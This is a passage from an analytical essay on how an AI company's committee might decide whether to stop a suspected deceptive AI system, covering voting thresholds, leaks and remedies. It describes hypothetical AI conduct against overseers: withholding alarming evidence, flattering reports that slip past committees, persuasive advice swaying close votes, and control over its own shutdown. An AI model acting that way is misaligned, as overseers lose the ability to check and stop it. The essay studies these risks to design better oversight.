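Partial measures become more likely because the losers still have power after the vote. At 0.30, the six members who want to continue could outvote the other four. They may still offer closer monitoring, because the four can resign, complain to a director or talk to a reporter, and monitoring is less damaging to the majority than any of these. Such a restriction only has to satisfy the minority, which is easier than removing the danger. Forecasters should expect measures that barely hinder the majority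 and give the minority a visible concession, such as a review date. Planners can get better compromises by preparing several restrictions that engineers could apply the same day, so that members have options between stopping and doing nothing, as in the earlier menu example. The best restrictions also produce new evidence, like the memory lock in *AI 2027*.

A leak can change the decision without adding any evidence. Suppose that after a leak, the members with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.50 expect to explain their votes to Congress, and each lowers their threshold by 0.25. The committee then stops the system when p reaches 0.25. But executives may respond to a leak by showing the next transcripts to fewer people. A public resignation can also backfire. If the members at 0.05 and 0.10 resign in protest and nobody replaces them, but a stop still needs six votes, the remaining eight will not stop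 the system until p reaches 0.60.

The dispute over Altman's dismissal suggests that staff protest can help or hinder a stop, depending on whether employees believe the alarm. Forecasters should therefore find out what the staff believe before predicting a protest's effect. A leaked memo is good evidence that somebody inside expected to lose the argument, but unless it includes the transcripts, it is weak evidence about the AI system itself.

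### How a rival may read a compromise

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, held a crisis exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) draws on that exercise and cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people tend to see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are.

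An AI company might keep a system running after an alarm even though four of the ten members of the group deciding wanted to stop it and two more were close to joining them. A rival that learns only that the company investigated, added some monitoring and kept the system running could easily infer that the company thinks the alarm was false, or hopes to gain ground while others hesitate. In a trust dilemma, where each side will stop if it expects the other to, this mistake could lead the rival to end its own pause just before the company was ready to begin one.

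A related misreading occurs in the AI Futures Project's story about competing AI systems. After the American president shuts down Agent-4, most of the Chinese experts are unsure why, but they lean towards thinking he did it because Agent-4 would not support American ambitions. This explanation fits their leaders' existing belief that the United States wants global dominance. Their own AI system has also steered them towards this explanation, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of human bias.

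Rivals may be less forgiving of an accident when AI is involved. Chivvis and Kavanagh report an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

A company can reduce the danger that others will misread a restriction by saying that it is temporary and what would turn it into a full stop. But this also reveals that the company's leaders are divided, which a rival might exploit. Before a government responds to a rival's move, its analysts can take the less risky precaution of writing at least one explanation of the move in which nobody intended the result.

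### What each model predicts

In a 1968 paper for the RAND Corporation, Allison called his models "rational policy", "organization process" and "bureaucratic politics". The table uses their later names and applies the models to a company with a suspect AI system.

| | Rational actor (I) | Organisational behaviour (II) | Governmental politics (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence arrives | The company stops once the expected loss exceeds the cost | It matters if it reaches a team whose procedure covers it | It matters if it changes a pivotal member's vote |
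| Most likely response | The option with the best expected result | A measure that staff have already built | A partial measure with enough support |
| Two members are replaced | No change | Little change | Possibly the opposite decision |
| Someone leaks the evidence | A change only if the leak alters costs or risks | Lawyers and press officers follow their procedures | New people take part, and members reconsider their positions |
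| A rival pauses | The response depends on the payoffs | No change unless a procedure mentions rivals | One side gains an argument |
| The company orders a stop | The system stops | It stops late or incompletely | The losers try to delay, narrow or reverse the order |
| What to find out first | Estimates of danger and cost | Written procedures and results of drills | Who is undecided, and who can punish whom |

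A forecaster rarely knows which column applies but can give each a probability. Suppose p is 0.30, and a chief executive with a threshold of 0.20 is as likely to decide alone as the original committee is to vote. The chance of a stop order is then 50%. Evidence that raised p would not change that forecast until p reached 0.45, but learning who will decide would move it close to 0% or 100%.

### When the suspect system takes part

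If an AI company suspects its most capable system, that same system may be advising the people who must decide what to do, producing much of the evidence about itself, and running the software that would carry out a stop order. The missiles in Cuba had no such role in the American response. ExCom did depend on interested parties, but its members knew roughly what the Air Force wanted, whereas the company's executives may not know what the suspect system is trying to achieve, or whether it has any aim of its own.

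Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine this dependence growing gradually. By June 2027, OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-3, an earlier system, how to allocate resources and deal with the government, and they grow less sceptical as its short-term advice proves useful. On political questions, Agent-3 tends to agree with whoever is asking, though it isn't plotting against anyone. An adviser like that could push the committee's most worried and most relaxed members further apart, making agreement harder without anyone intending it.

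In the race ending, OpenBrain's later system, Agent-5, follows a plan to keep alarming evidence from the Oversight Committee and supply evidence that encourages the members to trust it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee had decided months earlier that things were probably fine. They explicitly don't claim that such a system would have unlimited powers of persuasion.

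AI systems can already out-argue skilled people in at least one setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

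The AI systems shifted opinions about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary people managed, and 4.6 more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising with the AI and studying its methods still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

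The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. When the researchers made it write replies of about 50 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as its accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

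Unlike these participants, executives would know that they were reading an AI's advice and would have a specific reason to distrust it. They also know more about the subject, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Points on an opinion scale can't be converted into probabilities of misalignment. But a small effect can decide a close vote. If p should be 0.46 and the system's advice leads the member whose threshold is 0.45 to estimate it at 0.44, the system keeps running. The fading of the effect over time won't help a committee that decides within a week, although it might help one that decides months later whether to restart.

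The experts at the Carnegie exercise were wary when the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI adviser. They immediately asked how it worked and compared its advice with that of the people in the room. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that such an adviser might slow decisions down and could either challenge groupthink or make it worse. They also expected the agency that owned the system to gain influence. An AI company's research department might gain influence in the same way if it wrote the system's instructions. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because its experts were meeting a hypothetical tool, whereas an AI company's staff may have relied on the suspect system for months. It also focused mainly on the risk of a faulty adviser rather than a deceptive one.

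Evidence that the system produces about itself should count for little. Suppose p, the probability that the system is deceptive, is 0.30, and the system reports that its logs contain nothing suspicious. An honest system would give this report 95% of the time, and a deceptive one would give it 90% of the time because it can predict what reassures people. By Bayes' rule, p should fall only to 0.29. A member who treats the report as an ordinary test that is right 80% of the time would lower p to 0.10. If all the members made that mistake, the more cautious of the two committees, which stops the system at 0.20, would keep it running when it should stop it.

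The AI Futures Project's story shows why this is hard to avoid. In it, two AI systems devise and run hundreds of tests on each other in a week, which would have taken human researchers months. One of them, Agent-4, draws attention to the other's most suspicious actions. Officials who can't repeat the tests have to judge between two systems that are both under suspicion and accuse each other.

Sharing one adviser also reduces the benefit of having ten members. If each member independently had a 70% chance of recognising a real danger, at least six would recognise it about 85% of the time. If all ten adopted the view of one adviser with the same 70% chance, the committee would recognise the danger only 70% of the time, and less often if the adviser were deceptive.

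In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Readers of the slowdown ending have objected that it would therefore be unlikely to let the committee lock its shared memory. One possible reply is that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. Another is that the committee could decide out of its sight and act before it could respond, but this is hard to believe if engineers need days to prepare the lock on computers that Agent-4 protects. The objection makes the slowdown ending less plausible and gives planners a reason to prepare a way to stop an AI before they suspect it of anything.

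### Four remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is advice from people who don't depend on the suspect system, using tools that it didn't build. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, outside researchers reduce groupthink as well as adding expertise. In the earlier example, a week of informative tests was worth 4 to the company, and tests that the system could always pass would be worth nothing. The company should therefore accept a loss of up to 4 to make the tests independent, which is twice the direct loss from a full stop. Independence has drawbacks because older tools work more slowly, outsiders need vetting, and every additional reader could leak. Multiple advocacy also needs advisers and tools that are independent of the system.

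Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a committee could also take the easier step of limiting AI-written advice to a page and allowing time between answers. Members would lose some useful detail, and the system could still be as persuasive as a well-prepared debater.

The more votes a committee needs to make a decision, the more the outcome depends on the default that applies when it can't reach one. Suppose the original committee needs seven votes for any decision. If the system keeps running by default, the committee stops it only once p reaches 0.50. If the system stops by default, it stops once p reaches 0.20, because fewer than seven members will then vote to keep it on. If the committee needs only six votes, changing the default only moves the stopping point from 0.45 to 0.40.

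The drawback of a default stop is false alarms. If one alarm in twenty is real, the company makes nineteen needless stops for each useful one. Staff may put up with this if each stop lasts an afternoon, but if it lasts two weeks they will be tempted not to report weak evidence. A default also gives power to anyone who can delay a meeting. A short automatic pause, followed by a vote at a fixed time, limits both problems.

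Naming one person to decide saves time and makes it clear who is responsible, which partly answers Krasner's objection that bargaining excuses leaders. But it replaces the committee's threshold with one person's. If the company picked one of the original ten members at random, there would be a 40% chance that they would stop the system at a p of 0.30, when the committee would not. At a p of 0.60, there would be a 20% chance that they would leave it running, when the committee would stop it. One person is also easier to pressure or mislead, and may be unreachable, so the company needs a deputy with the same authority.

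Companies can let any of several people order a short stop and require a named executive to approve the restart. If any of the ten members could stop the system, it would stop at 0.05. That is sensible only if restarting is quick and the company doesn't punish people for false alarms.

The remaining remedy is to check that staff have carried out an order. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes auditability, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing AI agents. For a stop order, the company could rehearse a stop in advance and have a separate team measure whether the system is still using computing power, through equipment the system doesn't control. Rehearsals interrupt work, the second team needs staff, and its access creates another security risk. Kokotajlo and colleagues also propose a check on the decision-makers. All members of their proposed committee,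 their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so that no member can secretly use it against the others. This would reduce members' privacy and give more people access to sensitive material that could leak.

Forecasters should estimate the chance that an order is given separately from the chance that it is carried out. If there is a 60% chance that the committee orders a stop by Friday, and a 70% chance that staff fully carry out such an order within a day, the chance that the system is off by Saturday is 42%.

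### When a single actor is good enough

Studying ten people takes time, and forecasters can often skip it. If all the members have thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45, a single threshold of 0.40 will be off by at most 0.05. Members with very different thresholds also vote the same way when the evidence is strong or weak enough. In the original committee, all ten would vote to stop at 0.90 and none would at 0.04.

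If one leader dominates the company, forecasters can use her threshold in place of the company's, provided that nobody else, such as the board or the computing supplier, can reverse her decision.

A single threshold can even describe a divided committee. An analyst who had watched the original ten members vote several times could predict their next vote correctly by treating them as one person who stops at 0.45. This method fails when two members leave, the voting rule changes or someone adds a third option. Bendor and Hammond point out that a single rational actor has transitive preferences: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A committee choosing among stopping, restricting and continuing may not have transitive preferences, in which case no single ranking would fit its votes.

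When a decision will be made before anyone senior hears of it, the duty staff's procedures are a better basis for predicting it than the company's goals or the committee's votes. For a forecast about twenty companies over several years, a single-actor model is usually more practical, because nobody can follow two hundred committee members and some of their differences will cancel out. The bargaining model is worth the effort when one organisation faces one important decision, the people who must agree are divided, and the evidence meets some of their thresholds but not others.
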